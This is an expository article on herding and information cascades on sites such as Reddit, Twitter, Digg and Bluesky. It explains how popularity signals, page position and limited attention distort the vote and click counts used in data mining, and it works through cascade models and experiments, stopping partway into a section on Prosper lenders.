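# Herding and information cascades online, and how they bias data mining

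## What herding and information cascades are, and why they matter to data mining

Herding occurs when people's choices become alike because they respond to one another's choices. It is common online, where websites show how many others have read, liked, rated or bought an item. An information cascade is a narrower state in which each person rationally follows earlier choices regardless of their own information, so later choices add no new information. Both cause problems in data mining, the computer-aided search for patterns in large collections of records, because analysts who count clicks and votes usually treat each one as a separate judgement.

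Suppose a post on Reddit, a website where users submit links and vote them up or down, has 1,000 upvotes. An analyst can't tell from the score alone how many independent opinions it represents. The number is 1,000 if every voter read the post and made up their own mind, but it may be only a few dozen if most of them upvoted because the score was already high.

In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) used a browser extension to log a year of Reddit activity by 309 volunteers. The volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, and in 73% of cases they had opened neither the content nor the comments first. People who vote this way have little to go on besides the headline, the post's score and its place on the page, so they may be following earlier voters, though they may also be judging the headline for themselves. Place on the page mattered a good deal, as the volunteers were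 about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. Among those who voted at all, 31% rarely looked before voting and 17% nearly always did, so the 73% is only a rough guide to any particular post.

### Herding, information cascades and sharing cascades

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, say that an investor herds if learning what others have decided reverses the decision she would otherwise have made. The same test works for votes. A user is herding if she upvotes a post that has 900 upvotes but would have scrolled past it if it had three. The score is a popularity signal, a visible trace of other people's choices.

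The test doesn't identify why people copy. Bikhchandani and Sharma list three motives: others may know something, a fund manager's pay may reward imitation, and some people like to conform. Copying can therefore be sensible or foolish. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) set up a game in which copying was foolish, because whichever option the minority chose paid more. Each of 1,997 participants played 11 rounds against 20 scripted players, and 30% still moved with the majority. This figure may somewhat overstate copying, because the scripted players only ever shifted towards cooperating, and participants who did the same for some other reason would also be counted.

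*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice does not depend at all on their private signal, which is what they know about an option before seeing what others chose. This is a stronger condition than being influenced by others. The usual example is a pair of restaurants in an unfamiliar town. A visitor has heard good things about the first, but finds it empty and the second full, and decides that so many diners probably know better. The visitor may well be right to follow them. But the next passer-by sees one more diner in the second restaurant and learns nothing of the recommendation for the first. From then on, the crowd grows without adding any information about which restaurant is better.

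Someone who gives the crowd some weight, but would still act on a strong opinion of their own, is herding without being in a cascade. An observer can still learn something from that person's choice, but would learn nothing from a choice made in a full cascade. In the simplest version of the model, two matching choices at the start are enough to set off a cascade, so in the extreme case 1,000 upvotes could rest on the judgement of two people. Real voters are unlikely to be so uniform, but the example shows how widely the number of independent judgements behind a vote count can vary.

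A **sharing cascade**, unlike an information cascade, is the tree of reposts that starts from one item. Suppose someone posts a funny photograph, 50 followers repost it, and their followers repost it in turn until 5,000 accounts have passed it on. If each person reposted it because it made them laugh, nobody set aside a private signal, so there was no information cascade. An information cascade can also form without any sharing, for example when shoppers in an app store pick the most downloaded program against their own reading of the description. The two can coincide, as when people pass on a rumour they privately doubt because so many others have passed it on.

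Writers often conflate the economists' information cascade with the resharing of posts. *A Bayesian model of information cascades* (2021), for example, starts from the economists' meaning and then describes resharing as something that produces such a cascade. Network scientists use the word even more loosely. *New Models and Methods for Formation and Analysis of Social Networks* (2017) applies "cascade" to almost anything that spreads from one part of a network to another, including product recommendations between friends and financial failures between firms. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that "herding" also has several meanings in economics, and that one of the founding papers used it for what most economists now call an information cascade.

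An analyst with a platform's full records can often rebuild a sharing cascade, because the software logs who reposted what and when. Identifying an information cascade requires knowing what people would have done if their private signals had been different, which no log records. A large repost tree is therefore evidence of reach, but the analyst has to establish by other means whether the people in it believed the item or had any reason to.

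### Umbrellas in the rain

When it starts to rain, people on a crowded street open their umbrellas within a minute or so. Almost all of them are responding to the rain rather than copying each other, but a chart of their behaviour would resemble a craze.

Bikhchandani and Sharma call it "spurious herding" when people with similar problems and similar information make similar decisions. Their example is a sudden rise in interest rates, which makes shares less attractive to each investor, so many sell at once. An online equivalent would be thousands of people searching for "earthquake" in the minutes after a tremor. In principle, the test for herding is whether people would do the same thing if they couldn't see what others were doing. They would still put up their umbrellas, but the restaurant crowd might never form.

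In practice, analysts can rarely hide information from the people they study. Bikhchandani and Sharma thought it might be impossible to distinguish imitation from other causes using market data, since many things can move people at the same moment. A summary from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) similarly criticized earlier empirical work on herding for treating clustered trades as proof, although a public announcement could have produced the same clusters.

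The difference matters because one crowd is better evidence than the other. If 500 people have each felt the rain, their umbrellas are excellent evidence of rain. If only 20 felt it and the other 480 looked at their neighbours, the same number of umbrellas is much weaker evidence. People's judgements can also be linked without any copying. If all 500 heard the same mistaken forecast, they might put up their umbrellas under a dry sky. None of them copied another, but all 500 were responding to the same error. Ruling out herding therefore does not fully establish that people's judgements are independent.

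### What data mining counts

Online data mining draws on what *Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019) calls social data, the digital traces that users produce or that others produce about them. Some of these traces are deliberate, such as posts and reviews, but many are by-products of other activities, such as searching or clicking. Analysts use them to improve the platforms, for instance by reordering search results, and to study the outside world, including election campaigns and outbreaks of disease.

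| Record | What analysts commonly infer from it | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Interest or relevance | A place at the top of the page |
| Votes | Quality or approval | A high score already on display |
| Star ratings | Satisfaction | The average that earlier buyers left |
| Searches | Illness, demand, concern | News coverage of the subject |
| Text of posts | Opinion or belief | Reposts and copied wording |

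The simplest way to use such records is to add them up or average them. The usual interpretation of the result assumes, though analysts seldom say so, that each person's error is independent of everyone else's. Suppose 1,000 strangers guess the weight of a parcel without conferring. Some guess too high and some too low, so the errors largely cancel, and the average tends to improve as more people guess. But if each guesser hears the running average first, an early guess that is far too high pulls the next few upwards, those pull up later ones, and the errors begin to fall in the same direction. Another thousand guesses will then make the average look more certain without bringing it much closer to the truth.

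Herding can therefore make an estimate look more precise than it is, and it can also shift the estimate itself. More data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Olteanu and colleagues make the general point that size alone does not improve data, quoting the statistician David Spiegelhalter's remark, from an article by the economist Tim Harford, that small-data problems "don't disappear because you've got lots of the stuff". They also ask whether a measurement captures what the analyst thinks it does. An upvote count that mostly reflects where a post stood on the page is a poor measure of approval, however many votes it contains.

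On most sites a vote is just a click, which makes the assumption hard to check. But in Wikipedia's elections for administrators (editors with powers such as blocking users), voters sign their votes and usually add a short reason. In *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) scored the reasons in a set of 198,275 votes from 2003 to 2013. Later voters more often just agreed with the nominator, writing phrases like "per nom", and less often cited evidence of their own. The shift was modest. Between the first and last voter, deferential language rose by about 0.12 of a standard deviation and citation of evidence fell by 0.08.

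The visible majority does not seem to have caused the pattern, which was weaker in landslides than in close contests. An information cascade driven by the tally would produce the opposite. Once Chen and colleagues allowed for how much text earlier voters had written, a voter's place in the queue no longer mattered. Late voters apparently felt that others had already made the case. By the available measures, the community did not choose badly as a result. Administrators whose elections contained more of this deference were no less active afterwards and no more likely to lose their powers for misconduct. The tally therefore worked tolerably well as a way of picking administrators, but it overstated how many people had added scrutiny of their own. The study relies on word lists and does not yet include human coding. A voter who wrote "per nom" may have read the candidate's whole record, but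 eighty such votes still do not provide eighty separate written assessments.

### An early warning

Enthusiasm for mining online data was high when *From Social Data Mining to Forecasting Socio-Economic Crises* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010) proposed observatories that would mine social and economic data on a huge scale to detect crises early. The white paper, written for an EU project called Visioneer, put the world's output of information at 1,200 exabytes in 2010, up from 150 in 2005. Its encouraging examples included Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from search requests, and the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that a group's pooled guess can be more accurate than most of its members' guesses.

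Section 4.4 of Helbing and Balietti's paper lists problems with data mining. Under the heading "information pollution", they describe unreliable comments, planted rumours, viral marketing, and users who manipulate rankings with multiple identities. They then add herding and the multiplication of certain kinds of information that accompanies it. They write that herding arises easily where information is plentiful, because of "a lack of overview and a desire to find hints for orientation".

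Helbing and Balietti suggest that people with more information rely more on each other. Nobody can survey everything on offer, so people look for a clue about where to start, and the easiest clue is what others have already chosen. Items that many people have chosen then spread further. This explanation is useful, though they give it in a single sentence and offer no data for it. Unlike most of the other pollution on their list, herding doesn't require anyone to lie or cheat, so deleting fake accounts would not remove it.

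The warning also applies to the paper's own examples. A crowd's pooled guess is most accurate when its members' errors are independent, and search counts reliably indicate illness only if people search because they are ill. Helbing and Balietti do not draw that connection, but they observe in the same section that most algorithms will return a number even when the conditions for using them do not hold. A program will average 1,000 ratings whether the raters worked alone or followed the first three.

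### From attention to estimate

The post with 1,000 upvotes can gain more votes because of the votes it already has. A reader with time for only a few posts looks at those near the top, takes the score as a hint about which are worth reading, and may then vote the way others have voted. The site ranks posts partly by their votes, so a new upvote helps to lift the post and raises its exposure, the chance that the next person sees it. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) models this part as a loop for question-and-answer sites. Existing votes affect an answer's display and rank, which affect who reads it and how they vote, and each new vote is added to the existing ones. The site's database stores the vote, but usually not what the voter had read or would have done with the score hidden. An analyst then adds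 up the stored votes and takes the total as an estimate of how good the post is, or of how many people independently thought it was good.

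## How scarce attention decides what people see

Anyone who opens Reddit or a newspaper's website can take in only a small part of what is there. In 1971 Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Deeshaa's *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention* (2015) reproduces the passage, in which Simon reasons that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so people with plenty of information have to ration their attention. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader. Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018) quotes Simon's suggestion that friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the cost of reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions.

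People can't click on, vote for or share an item that never caught their eye. The chance that a visitor responds to an item is therefore the product of two others:

**chance of a response = exposure × chance of responding after seeing the item**

Suppose 10,000 people visit a page with two equally appealing articles, and 5% of the people who see each article click on it. The first is at the top, where 60% of visitors see it, and the second is far down, where 6% do. The first gets 300 clicks and the second gets 30. An analyst who treats clicks as a measure of interest will conclude that the first article is ten times as interesting. Even if the second were twice as appealing as the first, it would get only 60 clicks.

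An analyst who knows how many people saw each article can divide clicks by viewers and get the same 5% click rate for both, which is roughly how search engineers correct click data. But sites often don't record who saw what. The few people who scroll to the bottom may also be unusually keen readers, which would make the lower article seem more appealing than it is, even after the correction.

### Position on the page

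Some of the gap that Glenski and colleagues found between the top and tenth posts on Reddit may be due to the posts' appeal, since voters push better posts up the page. To isolate the effect of position, researchers have to put the same items in different positions on the page.

*Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* (Lerman, 2016) describes an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Participants looked through a list of 100 items and recommended those they found interesting. Items in the first few places received roughly three to five times as much attention as items in the lower half, purely because of their position. Attention rose again near the end because some people started from the bottom.

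In *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 585 people chose posts from screenshots of Reddit's popular feed. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would choose it by about 40%, yet participants rarely mentioned position when they explained their choices. Position also did not significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. It apparently changed what people chose without changing what they thought of it, so an analyst would be wrong to treat their choices as a measure of perceived quality. The effect may well be larger on a live site, because participants had up to two minutes for ten posts, whereas ordinary users can leave whenever they like.

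Field data show a larger gap, although they are harder to interpret. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) ran a feed of posts about academic papers on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. A user was about four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never appeared higher than fifth. The feed put the newest posts first, so some of the difference could come from users preferring newer posts.

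### Separating visibility from interest

When a feed is in chronological order, researchers can work out roughly where an item appeared in it. In 2010, Twitter showed users the posts of the accounts they followed, newest first. Hodas and Lerman (2012), in *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, collected three weeks of tweets from that autumn. After filtering out spam, they had 2,072 web links shared by 487,000 users. They also knew who followed whom, so they could tell when each link arrived in each user's feed.

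To keep things simple, they looked at users who had received a link exactly once. They modelled the chance of a repost as the product of three terms, one each for the link's appeal, the number of accounts the user followed, and the time since the link had arrived. The last two terms mostly describe how likely the user was to notice the link.

In Hodas and Lerman's fitted curve, the chance that someone reposts a link falls from 3.4% for a person who follows ten accounts to about 0.6% for a person who follows 100. Reposts peaked about two minutes after a link arrived, probably because people read the page first, and then fell quickly. When the delay was ten times as long, the rate of reposting was about a fourteenth as high.

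After accounting for those two terms, the researchers could estimate how interesting each link was by comparing its actual reposts with the number expected for an average link. The number of people who shared similarly interesting links varied by a factor of up to 100,000. Some of that range is probably noise, since the estimate is unreliable for links that few people received. Even so, the number of shares was clearly a bad measure of how much a link appealed to the people who saw it.

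On Twitter, each repost put the link back at the top of followers' feeds, but on Digg, a news site where users voted for stories, a story stayed where it was and a badge beside it showed how many of the user's friends had voted for it. In *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion* (Hodas and Lerman, 2013), the same researchers fitted a separate formula to each site, using the Twitter links and about 3,500 Digg stories from June 2009. They forecast how often users would respond in the next 30 seconds, with average errors of 0.5% on Twitter and 1.5% on Digg. The forecasts were systematically wrong when they left out the effect of friends' recommendations, which was large on Digg.

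The badge may have made people more willing to vote for a story they had seen, but part of its apparent effect may be due to exposure. Hodas and Lerman acknowledge that stories with many votes were also easier to find elsewhere on Digg, for example by sorting on popularity. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, where exposure was more nearly equal, showing or hiding the numbers of upvotes and comments made no significant difference. This result is not conclusive, because every post came from a list of popular ones and the counts came from strangers.

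### Why attention fades

Most items get nearly all their attention soon after they appear. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, tracked the votes on 1,110 Digg stories minute by minute after they reached the front page. In their model, a story's vote count grows by a random percentage each minute. This growth is multiplied by a decay factor that falls from one towards zero, with a half-life of 69 minutes.

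Wu and Huberman attributed the decline in voting on Digg stories to a novelty factor, on the theory that people lose interest in old stories. But they also noted that a story usually stayed on the front page for one to two hours. A story sank down the site as it aged, so the vote counts alone can't show whether age or position caused the decline.

On Twitter, a link's age can be separated from its position in the feed, because a week-old link can still arrive at the top. Hodas and Lerman found that people were about as likely to repost such a link as a new one, for links up to ten days old. Links still circulating after ten days may be unusually durable, which would hide some loss of novelty, and Hodas and Lerman accept that sports results and weather forecasts do go stale. But position seems to explain most of the decline in attention as links age. They cite a 2002 story about United Airlines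 filing for bankruptcy protection, which Google News featured by mistake in 2008. Readers took it for current news, and the airline's share price plunged.

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2012), in *Why does attention to web articles fall with time?*, reached a similar conclusion from visits to 188 blog entries and news articles. In 151 cases, traffic fell as a power of the time since publication, meaning that each doubling of an article's age cut its daily visits by the same proportion. The rate of decline differed widely between blogs but was nearly the same for entries on the same blog, as one would expect if the blog's layout determined the rate. On one site, the owner added a single link at the top of the list each day, so a link's age in days was also its place in the list.

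Position can't fully explain where attention goes, however. *Modeling individual attention dynamics on online social media* (2025) studied people on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. Its model tied the decline in a user's engagement to how long the exchanges had lasted rather than their number. People evidently tire of a conversation even when they can still find it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found a similar decline among AI agents on the social site Moltbook, where their comments become less frequent as a post ages, much as human activity does.

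### Why information does not spread like a virus

Many models of sharing cascades use the mathematics of epidemics. In the simplest, each friend who shares an item creates a separate chance that a user will share it too. If that chance is 10% per friend, five friends give a 41% chance. Once the chance per friend passes a threshold, the item should reach a substantial part of the network.

Lerman points out that online content almost never reaches a large share of users. On Digg, a story about Michael Jackson's death reached about 5% of active users, the next most popular story reached under 2%, and the vast majority of front-page stories reached fewer than 0.1% of voters. On Twitter, few links reached more than 10,000 people.

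Her explanation is limited attention. In an epidemic, well-connected people catch the disease easily and pass it on to many others. Online, a person with hundreds of connections has a crowded feed and may never notice a given post, so the people best placed to spread an item are often the least likely to respond to it. Repeated recommendations don't always help, because a story on Digg had often dropped out of sight by the time several friends had voted for it. When researchers simulated sharing on Digg's network and gave each user only one chance to respond, the outbreaks were about a tenth of the size the epidemic model predicted and close to the size of real ones.

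Lerman is too quick to dismiss the simpler explanation for small cascades, that most posts aren't very interesting. She finds it hard to imagine that everything people share is dull, but a post can fail to spread just because most of the people who receive it find it dull. Limited attention and limited appeal both keep cascades small, and counting shares doesn't distinguish between them.

Among similar users, people are more likely to respond to an item when more of their friends have recommended it. Analysts who think of sharing as the spread of a virus have also been misled about this. Averaged over all users, the chance of responding seems to level off or even drop after several friends have shared an item, as if people grew tired of it. Hodas and Lerman argue that this pattern comes from mixing different kinds of user. Only people who follow many accounts can receive the same link from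 dozens of friends, and those people are less likely to respond to any given item.

### Attention and quality: a retracted study

If people see only a few items, they may miss the best ones. A reader who looks at five posts out of 100 at random has a 5% chance of seeing the best, and one who looks at 20 has a 20% chance. In *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017) simulated a social network in which each user either posted something new or reshared one of the most recent items in their feed. Better items were more likely to be reshared. An item's quality had less effect on how widely it spread when users posted more new material or looked at fewer items before choosing.

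The paper became famous for a stronger claim. After setting the model's parameters from Twitter and Tumblr data, the researchers concluded that low-quality information was just as likely to go viral as high-quality information. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the study on 7 January 2019 at the researchers' request. An editor's note to Akpan's *Study retracted* (2017), a news story about the research, gives the reasons as a software bug and a discrepancy in the modelling. Co-author Filippo Menczer told Lee, in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted*, that one of the researchers had found the errors the previous spring and that they contradicted the published conclusion.

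The weaker result, that overload makes it harder for good items to win, still stands. Menczer told Lee that limited attention is an important ingredient but doesn't seem enough, at least in this model, to explain why misinformation spreads. A preprint of the paper still contains the claim that high-quality information has "little advantage", which calls for the same caution.

Qiu and colleagues also compared Facebook shares of 742 articles that supported true claims or debunked false ones with shares of 383 that did the reverse, and found the two groups about equally likely to spread widely. This is weak support for the original claim. The articles came from a site whose reporters chose claims already circulating on social media, so articles that nobody shared had little chance of entering the sample.

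### What people saw is seldom on record

Modern feeds make exposure harder to reconstruct, because a program chooses the items for each user and outsiders rarely see its choices. Researchers have found partial workarounds. For *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), TikTok users donated their browsing histories, which list when they started each video. The time between one start and the next shows how long they spent on the first video, and dividing that by the video's length gives the share watched. But the last video before a break has no usable end time.

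Greenwood and Garg had a more direct record of what people saw, because their own program sent Bluesky a list of posts whenever someone opened the feed. They knew which posts it had sent, but not how far each user had scrolled.

Other researchers have to infer exposure from behaviour. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates what would happen if a platform switched to a chronological feed. It lacks data on who follows whom, so it assumes that users follow any account they engaged with in the previous period. This misses accounts that a user reads every day but never reposts. The estimate of what people saw therefore depends partly on how they engaged, even though the method is meant to separate the two.

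### Shortcuts

People with too much to read favor some kinds of information over others. *The Dark Side of Information Proliferation* (Hills, 2018) argues that as information passes from person to person, it loses whatever people fail to notice, remember or repeat. What remains tends to fit existing beliefs, be negative, report what other people think or do, or seem to reveal a pattern. This selection becomes stronger as more items compete for attention. In one experiment that Hills describes, people passed a balanced account of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, from one to the next. The benefits soon dropped out of the account, while the risks remained and people added unsupported claims about them.

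Herding comes from selection for social information. Hills grants that copying is often sensible, especially when mistakes have serious consequences and other people are well informed. It also helps groups solve easy problems faster, but on hard problems, groups whose members watch each other closely tend to settle too early on a mediocre answer. The article gives a psychological basis for Helbing and Balietti's one-sentence explanation of herding, but it is a review and doesn't measure how much more people copy when they have more to read.

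Hodas and Lerman found that Digg users with more friends needed more recommendations before they voted for a story. People seemed to respond to the proportion of their friends who had voted for it, not the number. Five votes might persuade someone with ten friends but have little effect on someone with 200. If so, users with the most friends are most likely to act on stories that are already popular among their friends, rather than copying everyone they follow.

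## How following others' choices becomes an information cascade

People can have good reasons to copy each other, reason correctly, and still make the wrong choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, explained how, using models in which people choose one after another. Each person sees what earlier people chose, but not what those people knew.

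### Person by person

Suppose people decide one after another whether to download a new app, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private signal of its quality from the description and screenshots. The signals are independent, and each is right with probability *p*, which is 0.7 in this example. Everyone cares only about getting a good app.

Ana goes first. She has only her own signal, so she downloads the app if the signal is favourable and skips it otherwise.

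Ben can infer Ana's signal from her choice. If she downloaded the app and his signal is also favourable, he downloads it too. If his signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Cleo goes third. Suppose Ana and Ben both downloaded the app. Both would do so 59.5% of the time if it were good and 19.5% of the time if it were bad, so the odds are now about 3 to 1 that it is good. If Cleo's own signal is unfavourable, it counts against the app by 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. The combined odds are still about 1.3 to 1 that the app is good, so she downloads it despite her own signal.

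Cleo would also have downloaded the app with a favourable signal, so her choice doesn't reveal which signal she had. Dev, who is fourth, therefore learns no more from the earlier choices than Cleo did, and he downloads the app too, as does everyone after him. The information cascade started with Cleo, the third person, and in this model it never stops by itself.

If Ana and Ben choose differently, their signals must have been opposite. Cleo then follows her own signal, just as Ana did, and Dev is in Ben's position. A cascade begins as soon as the numbers of downloads and skips differ by two.

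### The chance of a wrong cascade

Suppose the app is in fact good, so the wrong cascade is the one in which everybody skips it. Ana and Ben can make three combinations of choices:

- **Both download it.** Ana's signal is right, and Ben's is either right too or wrong with the coin landing her way. The chance is p × [p + (1−p)/2] = p(1+p)/2, or 59.5%.
- **Both skip it.** By the same reasoning, the chance is (1−p) × [(1−p) + p/2] = (1−p)(2−p)/2, or 19.5%.
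- **They differ.** The chance is p(1−p), or 21%.

When they differ, the next two people start again with the same chances. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore the chance that a pair both choose wrongly, divided by the chance that a pair agree:

**chance of a wrong cascade = (1−p)(2−p) / [2(1−p+p²)]**

At p = 0.7, this is 0.195 / 0.79, or about 25%. It is also about 25% for a bad app that everyone downloads. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that one has begun is 79% after two people and 96% after four.

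| Chance that a signal is right | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of 3 separate signals is wrong | A majority of 101 separate signals is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 35% | 2% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 22% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 10% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 3% | practically 0 |

A million people in the queue do only slightly better than one person alone, and worse than three people who decide separately and then vote. With 101 separate signals at p = 0.7, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 tries. Together, the people in the queue have far more information than those 101 signals contain, but their choices reveal almost none of it.

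The order in which signals arrive can decide the outcome. If the first four are favourable, favourable, unfavourable and unfavourable, everyone may download the app. If the same four arrive in reverse order, everyone may skip it. This path dependence doesn't require anyone to be stubborn or conformist.

Banerjee gives an extreme version of the restaurant example, in which restaurant A starts with a 51% chance of being the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 have signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels out the first's, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A. All the others follow. If she had gone to B, the third diner would have inferred her signal and chosen B, as would everyone else. Banerjee calls the harm her choice does to later diners a "herd externality".

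Most of Banerjee's paper is about a harder problem, in which only one option in a continuous range gives any reward. Some people have a tip about which one it is. If half of them have tips and half of the tips are right, his formula gives a one-in-three chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however many people try. If they chose without seeing each other's choices, about a quarter would find it. His remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing anyone else's choice. Two of them will pick the same option only if both are right, so everyone who comes later can safely follow the match. A website could do something similar by hiding its download counts from early visitors.

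### Why cascades break easily

After 1,000 downloads, the odds that the app is good are still about 3 to 1, because nobody after Ben has added any information. If a magazine then publishes an unfavourable review that is as reliable as one person's signal, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1. The next person's own signal outweighs these odds, so that person follows it and the cascade ends, though a new one may soon start in either direction. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that even a review slightly less reliable than a single signal would be enough to end the cascade.

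They also calculated that when signals are right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. An average of one public release of information per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

Even a suspicion that things have changed can break a cascade. In an example from their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues suppose there is a 5% chance that the better choice has switched after the 100th person. The 101st person goes back to using their own signal, and the crowd ends up reversing more than 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the better choice switches.

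But a public review can do harm if it comes too early. If a review that is right 71% of the time appears before Ana chooses, it outweighs each person's own signal, so everyone follows it and the crowd is wrong 29% of the time instead of 25%. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept junior judges from following the senior ones.

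Crowds that form for reasons other than an information cascade are more stable. People join a messaging service because their friends are on it, and each new member gives others more reason to stay. A bad review will have little effect on such a crowd, however much or little information is behind it.

### Stronger signals, visible results and free timing

In the app example, no private signal is stronger than 2.3 to 1, so a modest lead in the public evidence outweighs them all. But some people may know much more, such as a programmer who has read the app's code. The economists Smith and Sørensen studied this possibility in 2000. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that the result depends on whether signals are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how convincing they can be.

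The argument is easiest to follow with logarithms, because they let us add independent pieces of evidence. Let *R* be the log odds that the app is good given everyone's earlier choices, and *r* the log odds from one person's signal. The person downloads the app if *R* + *r* is above zero. If *r* always lies between −M and M, no one's signal can change their decision once *R* is above M or below −M. If signals are unbounded, the next person's signal always has some chance of outweighing *R*. A long run in which no one goes against the crowd is evidence for the crowd's choice, and people eventually settle on the right one.

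A correct herd may take a very long time to form, however. For some distributions of signals, the expected wait is infinite. We can't tell from data whether decisive signals are extremely rare or don't exist, so Smith and Sørensen's result gives little reason to trust any particular download count.

People can also reveal more when they have more than two options. If they can choose any point on a continuous scale and even small changes in their beliefs move their choice, others can work out what they know and no cascade forms. A few extra options don't necessarily help. Suppose people choose a number to match a true value of 0 or 1, and the penalty is the squared error. With signals that are right 70% of the time, adding a middle option of ½ makes things worse, because everybody picks it to be safe. Five options reduce the error considerably. But when signals are right only 51% of the time,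 even 49 options are no better than three.

Seeing how earlier choices turned out helps people choose better, but it doesn't always lead them to the best option. For example, if one app is worth either 1 or −1 to its users and a rival is worth either 2 or −2, people may keep choosing the first app once it turns out well and never discover that the rival was twice as good. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a more successful case from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers were offered hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old kind. The share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers disliked the taste. The 1992 paper presents this as a possible wrong cascade that corrected itself, but it may be better evidence for learning from results, since the villagers had tasted the corn by then.

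People can usually also decide when to act. Those who know least gain most by waiting to see what others do, so the best-informed person tends to move first. In one model that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, everyone else waits until that person acts and then follows at once. This looks like overwhelming agreement but reflects only the first person's information. Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue in *On the Robustness of Herds* that when investors choose their own timing, herds can form even if investors can vary the size of their investments or see market prices. Critics had argued that either condition would make herds disappear.

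### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory experiment in 1997. In such experiments, the experimenter picks one of two states at random, for example by choosing between two urns. Participants each receive a private clue, such as the colour of a ball from the chosen urn, and take turns guessing the state. They hear each other's guesses but not each other's clues. Cascades formed in Anderson and Holt's sessions, and some led participants to guess the wrong state.

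In later experiments, people followed others less readily than the model predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments. When following others was the better choice, most participants still stuck with their own signal. On average, they went against it only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified doing so.

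*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012), a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, confirmed the bias but found it was smaller. Weizsäcker had judged which choice was better by counting how often each turned out to be right in the data, but luck affects these counts when each situation is repeated only a few times. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues instead used the game's true odds, which the participants had been told. In their set of 30,683 decisions, people went against their own signal half the time when it had a 61% chance of being wrong, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis.

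When following others was the better choice, participants did so 60% of the time, not 44%. They earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid. A working-paper version of the original study, Weizsäcker (2008), had put that figure at 53%. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite one experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias nearly disappeared. People probably do rely too much on their own signals in these games, but not by much.

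This mistake helps everyone who chooses later. If Ben and anyone else in his position always followed their own signals instead of tossing a coin, two matching choices would mean two matching signals. The chance of a wrong cascade at p = 0.7 would then fall from 25% to about 16%.

*Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2012) used quiz questions with two possible answers, which are less artificial than urns and coloured balls. In the first of two experiments, 120 students in two groups answered 120 questions alone, then answered them again after seeing how many earlier members of their group had picked each answer. This gave 240 sets of answers under each condition.

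Seeing the counts pushed the groups to extremes. At least 95% of students were right in 69 of the 240 sets, up from three when they answered alone, but fewer than 15% were right in 38 sets, also up from three. An analyst who saw only the final counts would find near-unanimity in both cases. The risk of a wrong majority was greatest when hardly anyone knew the answer. After Mori and colleagues excluded questions that seemed to mislead people, students working alone had been right about half the time in 38 sets. With counts on display, the majority was wrong in 18 of those sets, but in none of the 77 sets where at least 65% had been right alone.

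Mori and colleagues also tried paying more for correct answers that few others had chosen. This made the crowds much less lopsided, with only seven sets below 15% and 13 above 95%. But wrong majorities were almost as common, with 22 in the 167 sets they kept, compared with 25 when students saw ordinary counts.

### Copying good and bad lenders

Some people online are much more worth copying than others, whereas participants in laboratory experiments usually have signals of about equal quality. In *Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online*, Dambanemuya, Wachs and Horvát (2023) studied Prosper, an American website where many people each lend a small part of a stranger's loan. Their data covered 27,624 loans from 2005 to 2008, with more than 3.5 million contributions. Lenders could see the latest contributions to a loan and click through to each contributor's lending history.

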